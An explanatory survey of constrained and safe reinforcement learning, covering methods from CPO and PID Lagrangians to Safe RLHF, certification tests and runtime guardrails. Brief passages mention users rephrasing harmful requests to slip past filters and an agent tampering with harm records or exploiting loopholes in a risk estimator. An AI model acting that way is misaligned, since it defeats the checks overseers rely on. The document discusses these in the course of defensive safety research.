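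The averages overstate how well the Lagrangian methods did with Doggo, the hardest robot. PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05, so these robots were safe mostly because they achieved almost nothing. CPO's breach with Doggo was 1.07, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO's. Results were better with Point, where TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.57 and a breach of only 0.014.

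Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's breaches of the threshold to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned safety margin used in the 2017 experiments, and they warn that their hand-tuned settings may not be the best for any of the methods.

Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the share of training steps that were unsafe. A lower share means fewer unsafe events, but it does not show when they happened. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same score as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly better. For example, the delivery robot's seven-round cycle would score the same as its best policy.

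### Damping the oscillations

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits and encouraged researchers to return to the simpler primal-dual loop. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made that loop steadier with PID control, a standard tool from control engineering.

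A neural network policy changes gradually, so its cost rises and falls in waves rather than jumping between two values. The usual update makes the multiplier a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the threshold, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the threshold. By then the multiplier is too high, and the cost keeps falling below the threshold. The multiplier then drops, the agent becomes less careful, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations like this, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks.

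The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Suppose the policy has a single parameter x, training minimises f(x), and the constraint is g(x) = 0. If both x and the multiplier change continuously, then

acceleration of x + (a + βb²) × velocity of x + αbg(x) = 0

where b is the slope of g at x and a depends on the curvature of f and g. The last term pulls x towards the constraint like a spring, and the middle term acts like friction. The usual update has β = 0, so if a is small, x swings back and forth for a long time. Making the multiplier also respond directly to the current excess adds βb² to the friction, and this is never negative.

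The complete update is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D R)

Δ is the current excess over the threshold. I is the running sum of the excesses, which cannot fall below zero. R is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. The three parts are proportional, integral and derivative control, hence the name PID. Without the integral part, a small, permanent breach could remain. The derivative part raises the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to climb, even if the cost is below the threshold.

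When the robot Doggo had to press buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried, and the reward stayed high. Derivative control kept the cost from overshooting the limit in the same task. Stooke and colleagues also ran four tasks with a wide range of values for K_I and added up the cost above the limit, without letting rounds below the limit offset it. Proportional control reduced this total in all four tasks, except when K_I was very large. A large K_I can remove oscillations without proportional control, but the multiplier then swings between extremes and the robot gets less reward.

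The best policy for the current multiplier is almost always to take a single route, so if every round still found that policy, PID control would not settle the delivery robot on one fast trip in seven. PID control helps when the policy changes a little at a time.

The speed of learning also depends on the units of the reward. If the operator multiplies all the robot's rewards by ten, the break-even multiplier becomes 1,143. With a step size of 500 and a starting multiplier of zero, the robot takes the fast route for 77 rounds before it switches, up from eight. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy when the multiplier is 1. With this rescaling, the learning curves were nearly identical in a test with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

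### Comparisons since Safety Gym

A later paper, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), supports the criticism of CPO and notes that the method's guarantee holds only with unlimited data. In practice, CPO's cost oscillates around the limit and often overshoots it by a lot, partly because estimates of the cost advantage are noisy and partly because the constraint has no effect on an update until the policy is already close to the limit. The paper adds that CPO and related methods often satisfy constraints less well than barrier methods, whose penalty grows steeply as the cost approaches the threshold. But according to Stooke and colleagues, barrier methods give suboptimal policies and typically assume that the agent is already within the limit.

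In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng attributes breaches to seeking the highest possible performance in every update. This pushes the policy to the edge of what the threshold allows, where a small error is enough to breach it. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a breach is likely and otherwise continues to improve the reward. It achieved task performance similar to that of leading methods and, in the best case, reduced violations by 99%.

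No algorithm has performed best in every comparison. CPO enforced the limit better than a primal-dual method in the 2017 experiments, but worse than the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. Researchers still build on CPO. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from CPO's update.

### Staying below the threshold while learning

All of these methods can breach the threshold during training. Ray and colleagues point out that standard agents without a model of the environment or a memory of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent that must meet the threshold from its first episode needs some knowledge in advance.

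Many algorithms explore optimistically, assuming the best plausible outcome for anything they have not tried much, and this makes it harder to stay below a threshold. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) gives an example with two states. Each step in state 2 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while each step in state 1 brings neither. From either state, the agent moves to the other with probability 50%, except that one action in state 1 leads to state 2 with a higher, unknown probability. If that probability is 80%, an agent that always takes this action spends about 62% of its time in state 2, so its average cost is about 0.62 per step. An ordinary optimistic algorithm settles on this policy even if the limit on average cost is 0.55.

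Singh and colleagues have the agent choose a plausible model of the environment together with a policy that meets the limit in that model. The real environment may be worse than the model, so the policy can still breach the limit. They prove that the total excess over the limit grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T steps. In this total, steps below the limit offset steps above it.

A pessimistic agent instead assumes the highest plausible risk. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the slow route has a risk of 0.5% but knows nothing about the fast one. It has to assume that the fast route's risk could be 100%, so to keep its expected risk within 1%, it can take that route only once in 199 trips. As it gains experience, it can lower this estimate and take the fast route more often.

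Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way to calculate such a figure. For each state and action, the agent counts which states have followed. The counts give an average estimate of the risk over the next few steps, and a variance that reflects how little the agent has seen. Cantelli's inequality then gives an upper limit:

P(risk ≥ mean + t) ≤ variance / (variance + t²)

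For 90% confidence, t is three standard deviations. Suppose the robot starts its counts with one imaginary collision and one imaginary safe trip, then makes 100 fast trips with four collisions. Its mean estimate is 4.9% with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 11.3%. It can now take the fast route once in 22 trips. But if it had taken the fast route only once in 199 trips until then, those 100 fast trips would have required almost 20,000 deliveries.

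Mitta and colleagues use their estimate to stop the agent from taking very risky actions and otherwise let it explore freely. They assume that the agent can tell which nearby states are unsafe, which is reasonable when a robot can see an obstacle but not when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Another method, a "shield", blocks unsafe actions but needs a model of what can go wrong. Some agents instead hand over control to an expert or a safe backup policy when the risk becomes too high.

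An agent can also be pessimistic about the threshold. In *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023) subtract a margin from the threshold that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The total violation then stays below a fixed bound however long the agent learns. This is a weak total, in which cautious episodes cancel out breaches, and the bound may be very large. One factor in it is H³S²A/m², where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and m is a known amount by which some policy can stay below the threshold. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and m = 1, that factor is 200,000, and halving m quadruples it.

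Lyapunov methods take their name from a tool for proving that physical systems are stable. They give each state s a number L(s), an allowance for the cost from there to the end of the episode, and permit only policies that satisfy

expected cost of this step + expected L(next state) ≤ L(s)

Adding this up over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most the starting value of L, so it is enough to set that value at or below the threshold. For the delivery robot, allowances of 1% at the depot, 4% in the yard and 0.5% on the slow route permit at most one fast trip in seven. Designers can construct the allowances from a policy they already know to be safe, then share out the part of the threshold that policy leaves unused. Stooke and colleagues report that these methods gave mixed improvements over the Lagrangian methods in experiments, took considerable work to implement, and lacked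 clear guidance on tuning.

Some theorems guarantee no breaches during learning, but they require strong assumptions. Kalagarla and colleagues explain that existing methods with zero or bounded violation either assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities or a safe policy, or meet the constraint only with high probability. For example, the DOPE algorithm (Bura et al., 2022) has no breaches with high probability if it starts with a known safe policy. Kalagarla and colleagues' method does not need a safe policy to start from, but it allows some breaches.

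The robot can explore only if its starting policy's risk is some way below the limit. If the slow route had a risk of exactly 1%, the pessimistic robot could never try the fast route, because taking it on even one trip in 1,000 might push its risk over the limit. The operator also has to be right about the starting policy's risk. If the slow route's true risk is 1.2% and not 0.5%, the robot exceeds the limit from its first delivery, however carefully it explores.

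## How is a threshold checked before release and kept in use?

Training produces a policy and an estimate of its risk, and the estimate tends to be too low. Suppose the operator saves 20 versions of the delivery robot's policy, each with a true collision risk of 1.5% per trip, and keeps the one with the fewest collisions in its last 200 trips. Each version has about a 5% chance of having no collisions in those trips, so there is a 63% chance that at least one version has none. The operator would then pick a version with an estimated risk of zero, although it is no safer than the others. An algorithm that adjusts its policy after every batch of trips makes this kind of selection thousands of times.

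### A test on fresh episodes

A sound test starts after training has finished:

1. Freeze the policy and choose a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Run new episodes under the conditions in which the policy will work.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the expected cost. The formula must give a figure below the true expected cost at most 5% of the time.
4. Release the policy only if the bound is no higher than the threshold.

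The simplest case is a test without a single collision. If trips are independent and the risk is p, the chance of n clean trips is (1 − p)^n. A policy that breaches the threshold d therefore has a clean record with probability below (1 − d)^n, so it is enough that

(1 − d)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

For a threshold of 1%, this gives 299 trips. For 6.7 in 10 million, the threshold that matched the human couriers' record, it gives about 4.5 million trips, which would take the couriers three years. A simulator can run that many trips much faster, but the result applies only to the simulated yard.

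Safe policies often fail this test too. A robot that always takes the slow route has a risk of 0.5%, half the limit, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a collision. With 1,700 trips, the operator can allow up to ten collisions at the same confidence, and this robot then passes about 76% of the time. The policy with the highest reward, which takes the fast route one time in seven, has a risk of exactly 1% and almost always fails. An operator who wants to certify a risk limit of 1% therefore has to train the robot to a stricter limit.

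*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to harmful answers from language models. It also gives 299 trials for a rate of 1%, and it calculates how much a run of harmless answers should change the odds between two possible rates. A run of 138 only doubles the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and a run of 458 raises them tenfold.

Testing more policies raises the chance that one above the risk threshold passes. If an operator tests 20 policies whose risks are all just above 1%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the permitted error by 20 solves this, but each policy then needs 597 clean trips to pass. Reusing test trips to improve the policy is worse, because the trips become training data. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues,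 2025) compares this to an exam whose answer sheet the student has already seen.

Kim and colleagues' method reuses the data and corrects for the reuse. A classifier predicts whether an action is safe, and the method measures how often it is right on labelled test examples. For each example, the method assumes the least favourable output within a set distance of the classifier's actual output. This gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the distance is large enough and similar inputs produce similar outputs. Kim and colleagues report outcomes up to 140 times safer than those of earlier methods at similar performance.

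### Algorithms that can return no solution

In 2019, Philip Thomas and co-authors made a safety test part of the learning algorithm itself, in what they called the Seldonian framework. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe its usual form. The algorithm splits its data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and uses the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's excess over the threshold. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

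P(excess of the returned solution ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted probability of error.

Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returns a policy satisfies the guarantee. The operator then has to use something else, such as an earlier model, which may not have passed any test.

With δ = 5%, a policy that breaches the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, but the share of released policies in breach can be much higher than 5%. If training only produces policies with a risk just above the 1% threshold, nearly 5% of them pass, and every policy the operator releases is in breach.

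### High-confidence training of language models

Chittepu and colleagues apply the framework to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that score well with a reward model learned from people's comparisons. Their method, HC-RLHF, also learns a cost model for harmfulness and limits the answers' average cost to a threshold τ, as the earlier method Safe RLHF does.

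During training, HC-RLHF imposes a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K depends on the number of answers in a training batch, B, and in the safety test, S:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√S

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.3 for 90% confidence. The factors 4 and 2, which the researchers chose by experiment, allow for the many candidates compared during training. With a batch of 64 answers and a test set of 4,000, K is about 0.69, and nearly all of it comes from the small batch.

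The final safety test uses fresh answers and adds a margin of only t/√S, or about 0.02 standard deviations in this example. A model in breach has a true excess above zero, and the algorithm can return it only if the upper bound on that excess is zero or less. The bound would then be below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ, so the algorithm returns a model in breach with probability at most δ.

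In the main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with the allowed failure rate δ set to 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result is reasonable support for the guarantee. But no candidate was unsafe, so the experiment did not show that the test can catch an unsafe model.

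They also trained a larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, once for each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the strictest two. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated them more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. A stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably reflects how well each training run went.

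One weakness of the guarantee is that the t-test assumes the average cost is normally distributed, which is plausible for thousands of graded scores but not for rare accidents. If a robot has no collisions in ten trips, the standard deviation of its costs is zero, so the t-test would put the upper bound on its risk at zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, assumes only that costs lie in a known range. But for a threshold of 1%, it would require about 15,000 trips without a collision, while the exact calculation requires 299.

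Second, the test measures the output of a learned cost model, not actual harm. The model learns only from comparisons, which it would fit equally well if every score were 5 higher. Somebody therefore has to check which answers score above zero.

### After release

A test before release is valid only for the conditions it covered. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) says engineers have to revisit a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, if the predictions behind it stop holding. The paper recommends monitoring for early warning signs during operation, with a fail-safe state for when the system cannot adapt safely.

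Counting accidents is a slow way to notice a problem. If a fleet's true risk were ten times the threshold of 6.7 in 10 million, it would have about one serious collision every 150,000 trips. At 10,000 trips a day, that is one every 15 days, and a few could easily look like bad luck. Near misses are more frequent, so they give an earlier warning.

A new policy can also start close to an old one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a policy already known to be safe to calculate how far an untested policy can depart from it without exceeding a chosen risk tolerance. Their guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, and they report that safe exploration from the first moment of deployment can improve performance. But these data provide information only about actions the safe policy sometimes takes, so records from a robot that never enters the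 yard cannot show how dangerous the yard is.

### Tracking the remaining budget

An agent under an anytime constraint, a limit on the running total in every episode, has to know how much of its budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, the budget z starts at the limit d and shrinks with each cost c:

z_0 = d, z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

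The agent gets its normal reward while z is at or above zero, and a large fixed penalty at every step once z falls below zero. A robot with a damage budget of 10 can therefore learn to drive normally with 9 units left and very carefully with 1. Because this method changes the environment, any standard algorithm can train the policy.

In theory, an infinite penalty keeps every episode within budget if any policy can do so, but Sootla and colleagues had to use a finite one. In a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. Raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, probably because such large values caused numerical problems.

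The tests covered five training runs per method, usually with 100 episodes each. In a pendulum swing-up task, the new method stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. In the double-pendulum task, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit only on average, staying under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. In a Safety Gym robot task, the new method still exceeded the budget in a few episodes. Even 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 0.6%, so these results cannot establish safety "with probability one".

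The method does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces them by using either a feedback controller or a second learning algorithm to change the starting budget as training proceeds.

Rare events also limit what an agent can learn about budgets. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on learning the smallest budget that an agent can guarantee to respect. The number of samples this learning needs is known only if every possible event has at least some minimum probability. Without that assumption, an event too rare to appear in the data could still cause the agent to exceed the budget.

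### Changing the threshold without retraining

When the budget is part of the state, an operator can change the limit by changing the starting value of z. Sootla and colleagues trained double-pendulum policies with a budget of 60 and then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but they exceeded the limit in a few episodes. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably.

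If a delivery robot's damage limit can be changed without weeks of retraining, an operator could tighten it as soon as a school term starts. But the robot behaves differently at each limit, so the operator needs separate test evidence for every limit they want to offer.

### Turning a budget into a limit on each action

Another approach leaves the trained policy alone and checks each action before the agent takes it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

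limit on the next action's cost = remaining budget / remaining steps

One method sets a limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the agent uses 2 units in the first 50 steps, the limit becomes 8/50, or 0.16. The method then lowers the limit in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the policy's chosen action would exceed the limit, the method replaces it with a fallback action.

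No action can use more than its share of what is left, so the total stays within the budget. For the same reason, the budget part of the limit stays level or rises while the method works as intended. After 99 steps without any cost, it would allow the last action to have a cost of 10, a hundred times the first limit. Only the traffic adjustment could then prevent a very unsafe final action, the kind the method is meant to prevent. A fixed maximum for each action would solve this problem.

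With the filter, the policy's average collision rate across four simulated driving tasks fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The rate fell from 11.2% to 1.2% when merging into traffic and from 4.5% to 0.7% at intersections. Because the comparison was with the same policy without any filter, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the budget formula. The guarantee requires accurate cost estimates and, at every step, a fallback action within the limit, which a car that is already skidding may not have.

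An action that is harmless in itself can still lead somewhere dangerous, such as a narrow passage where the robot cannot turn round. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that checks for this. The filter uses a set of plausible models of how the system moves, and a backup policy designed to be safe under all of them. It changes the chosen action as little as possible while keeping the expected future cost below a limit, assuming that the system then switches to the backup policy and that the worst of the plausible models is correct. The safety guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, because with unbounded random disturbances almost any system eventually leaves its safe region.

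### Filtering a language model's outputs

For a language model, a runtime check can score each answer and replace any that scores above a cut-off with a refusal. The operator can choose the cut-off using conformal risk control, which sets it from a calibration set, a collection of examples not used in training.

Suppose an operator has 500 calibration answers and wants to refuse at most 10% of answers on average. The operator can set the cut-off as low as the 50th-highest calibration score and refuse any answer that scores above it. If the next answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 501. The operator refuses it only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/501, just under 10%.

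*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends this to several filters in sequence, each with its own budget. Loosening the first filter sends more answers to the second, so the algorithm uses slightly stricter budgets when it sets the earlier cut-offs. Each filter then stays within its budget on average, and usually close to it.

The experiment used answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. Two of the three filters scored different kinds of harmful content, and the third measured how uncertain the model was about its wording. Over ten random splits of the data, the average risks were close to their limits. The answers that passed the filters had lower total unhelpfulness than those selected with Learn Then Test, an earlier method that is more conservative when it handles several constraints.

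These budgets, however, limit the refusals that a filter triggers rather than harm, so a smaller budget makes the filter let more answers through. Joshi and colleagues therefore guarantee that users will not face too many refusals, but they do not limit how many harmful answers reach users.

Conformal risk control can limit harmful answers if the calibration data include reliable labels of harm. With 99 labelled answers and a cut-off that stops every harmful one, the chance that the next answer is harmful and gets through is at most 1/100. This takes fewer examples than the 299 in the earlier test because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and some would give a filter with a risk above 1%.

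### When conditions change

Most of these guarantees assume that the conditions of use match those of the test. Suppose a robot takes the fast route one time in 14, has an overall risk of 0.75%, and passes a test against a 1% threshold. If the yard becomes busier and the risk on the fast route doubles to 8%, the robot's overall risk rises to 1.04%, which exceeds the threshold even though its policy hasn't changed.

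| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 299 clean trips | Chance of releasing a robot with a risk above 1% | Independent trips; same conditions in use |
| High-confidence RLHF | Chance of releasing a model whose average learned cost is too high | Same mix of prompts in use; average cost normally distributed |
| Remaining budget in the state | Total cost of every episode | Infinite penalty; optimal policy; a feasible budget |
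| Limit on each action | Total cost of every episode | Accurate cost estimates; a fallback action within the limit |
| Filter with a backup policy | Chance of leaving the safe region within a set number of steps | True dynamics among the plausible models |
| Several output filters | Average cost of refusals | New prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts |

The problem is harder for language models because users can deliberately change the conditions. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. If a request that triggers an unsafe response appears in only one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, it barely affects the average risk, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

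Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes acting before a change causes harm. The method forecasts how much the environment will change over the next few steps, and divides this by the size of change from which the agent has recovered safely in the past. If the ratio ρ is above 1, the limit on each action's risk tightens:

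new limit = normal limit − λ × (ρ − 1)

where λ sets the strength of the response. In simulated merging traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching, this mainly reduced safety violations just after a switch. But both the forecast and the measure of recovery come from past changes, so a new kind of change may trigger no response.

### Acting when the true model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that allows for the agent's model of the world being wrong. The method keeps many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. A guardrail rejects any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold under a cautious but still plausible theory.

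Suppose the robot has three theories about the yard, each with a prior probability of one-third. After some trips, the probabilities have changed.

| Theory | Current probability | Collision risk in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 70% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | 25% | 4% |
| Busy | 5% | 20% |

The average risk is 2.35%, so a guardrail that compared this average with a 5% threshold would let the robot into the yard. That would be a mistake if the yard is busy.

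To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the robot drops the "busy" theory and the highest remaining risk is 4%, so it may enter. With α = 0.016, it keeps all three theories, the highest risk is 20%, and the guardrail stops it.

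The guarantee requires the smaller value of α, one below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the plausible set forever, so the highest risk in the set is never below the true risk. This holds because, when the data come from the true theory, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For δ = 5% and a prior of one-third, α has to be below 0.0167. The bound does not require independent data, so conditions may change over time, as long as one of the theories describes how they change.

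The guarantee becomes very conservative when there are many theories. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, an agent chose one of ten actions at each of up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a limit. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, guardrails with α near zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. When α was near 1, the guardrails rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

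A limit on the risk of each action doesn't make a whole episode safe, even with a perfect model. Explosions were still frequent with a guardrail that used the true theory and allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%. To keep that chance to 1%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04%.

The true theory must also be on the list of candidate theories from the start, and someone must supply data about harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. While the recording system works, no data can tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both in the plausible set, so an agent could avoid tampering with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to calculate these probabilities for a realistic system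 and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the guardrail for a system that makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%. People choose a separate limit for the whole system, and the theorems bound the chance that training produces a predictor that exceeds that limit despite the guardrail.

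Measuring the increase in risk over doing nothing also helps when the pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot. A 1% limit on the risk itself would reject every action, including braking, but a limit on the increase lets the robot brake.

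## What happens when language models are trained under such thresholds?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each token is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. Nothing automatically registers a harmful answer the way the delivery robot's bumper registered a collision, so developers have to learn the cost function from people's judgements, as they already do with the reward.

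Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to maximize this reward minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which CPO also uses to limit the size of its updates. In this setup, people have to weigh usefulness and safety in a single preference, though the two often conflict. Refusing to explain money laundering, for example, is safer than explaining it in detail but less helpful to the person who asked.

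### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and made safety a constraint. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They also rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
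2. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, which should score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.
3. PPO trains the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost, while the usual primal-dual loop adjusts the multiplier λ to the recent average cost.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replaced it with the usual limit on the mean.

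Rating helpfulness and safety separately was easier for crowdworkers, who agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Some of this improvement must come from the new prompts and labels rather than the threshold.

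A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the threshold's effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, though, a fixed weight should be able to produce the same policy, given the right weight and the right KL penalty. The KL penalty gives each weight exactly one best policy, so the ties that made every fixed penalty fail for the delivery robot do not arise. Safe RLHF has the practical advantage of searching for the weight during training.

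### What a threshold of zero means

For the delivery robot, an expected cost of 0.01 is a 1% chance of a collision. A language model's cost is a learned score with no such unit. Safe RLHF trains the cost model so that

predicted probability that people label an answer unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

where C is the cost model's score for the answer. A score of zero therefore means 50%, the border between safe and unsafe. A score of −3 means about 5%, and a score of +5 more than 99%. These are at best rough guides, because the cost model also has to fit the rankings, and it makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe.

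So a threshold of zero does not rule out harm or limit it to any particular rate. Dai and colleagues used thresholds of 0, −3 and −3 in the three rounds. They trained a new cost model each time, so the two thresholds of −3 may not be equally strict.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They use the term "safety compensation" for the way very safe answers make up for unsafe ones.

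The mean score can be misleading. The two answers have a mean score of −2.5, and a single answer with that score would have about an 8% predicted chance of being unsafe. The average predicted chance for the two answers is about 50%.

If every answer a model gave scored either −10 (safe) or +5 (unsafe), up to two-thirds of its answers could be unsafe and the average would still meet a threshold of zero. Tightening the threshold to −3 would still allow 47%. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. A model that answers every dangerous request with a score of +5 can meet the threshold if enough of the other prompts are harmless, such as questions about cooking. Adding more of these prompts to the training set will make the model look safer even if it still answers dangerous requests the same way.

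To test whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had a mean cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on these prompts. At the end of their training runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their own method.

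Safe RLHF was doing what its specification required. Once the mean is below the threshold, the multiplier falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

### Counting only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimisation, replaces each cost with

C⁺ = max(C, 0)

and requires the mean of C⁺ to be zero. The costs −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Since C⁺ is never negative, its mean can be zero only if every answer is safe according to the cost model.

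In each batch, the algorithm trains on safe answers only to increase their reward. For unsafe answers, it weighs the reward against the cost using λ. It then updates λ:

new λ = min(λ + α × mean of C⁺, λ_max)

where α is a step size. An ordinary multiplier falls when the cost drops below the threshold, but the mean of C⁺ cannot drop below zero, so this λ can only rise or stay where it is. Peng and colleagues point out that it is not a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory relies on Slater's condition, that some policy meets the threshold with room to spare, and no policy can have a mean C⁺ below zero.

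A language model assigns almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the mean of C⁺ never quite reaches zero, and λ would keep growing without the cap λ_max. The cap was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the smaller Llama3.2-3B. Once λ reaches its cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty on unsafe answers, whose size the designer chose in advance.

The table shows Peng and colleagues' results, including those for SACPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

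| Model | Training method | Mean cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
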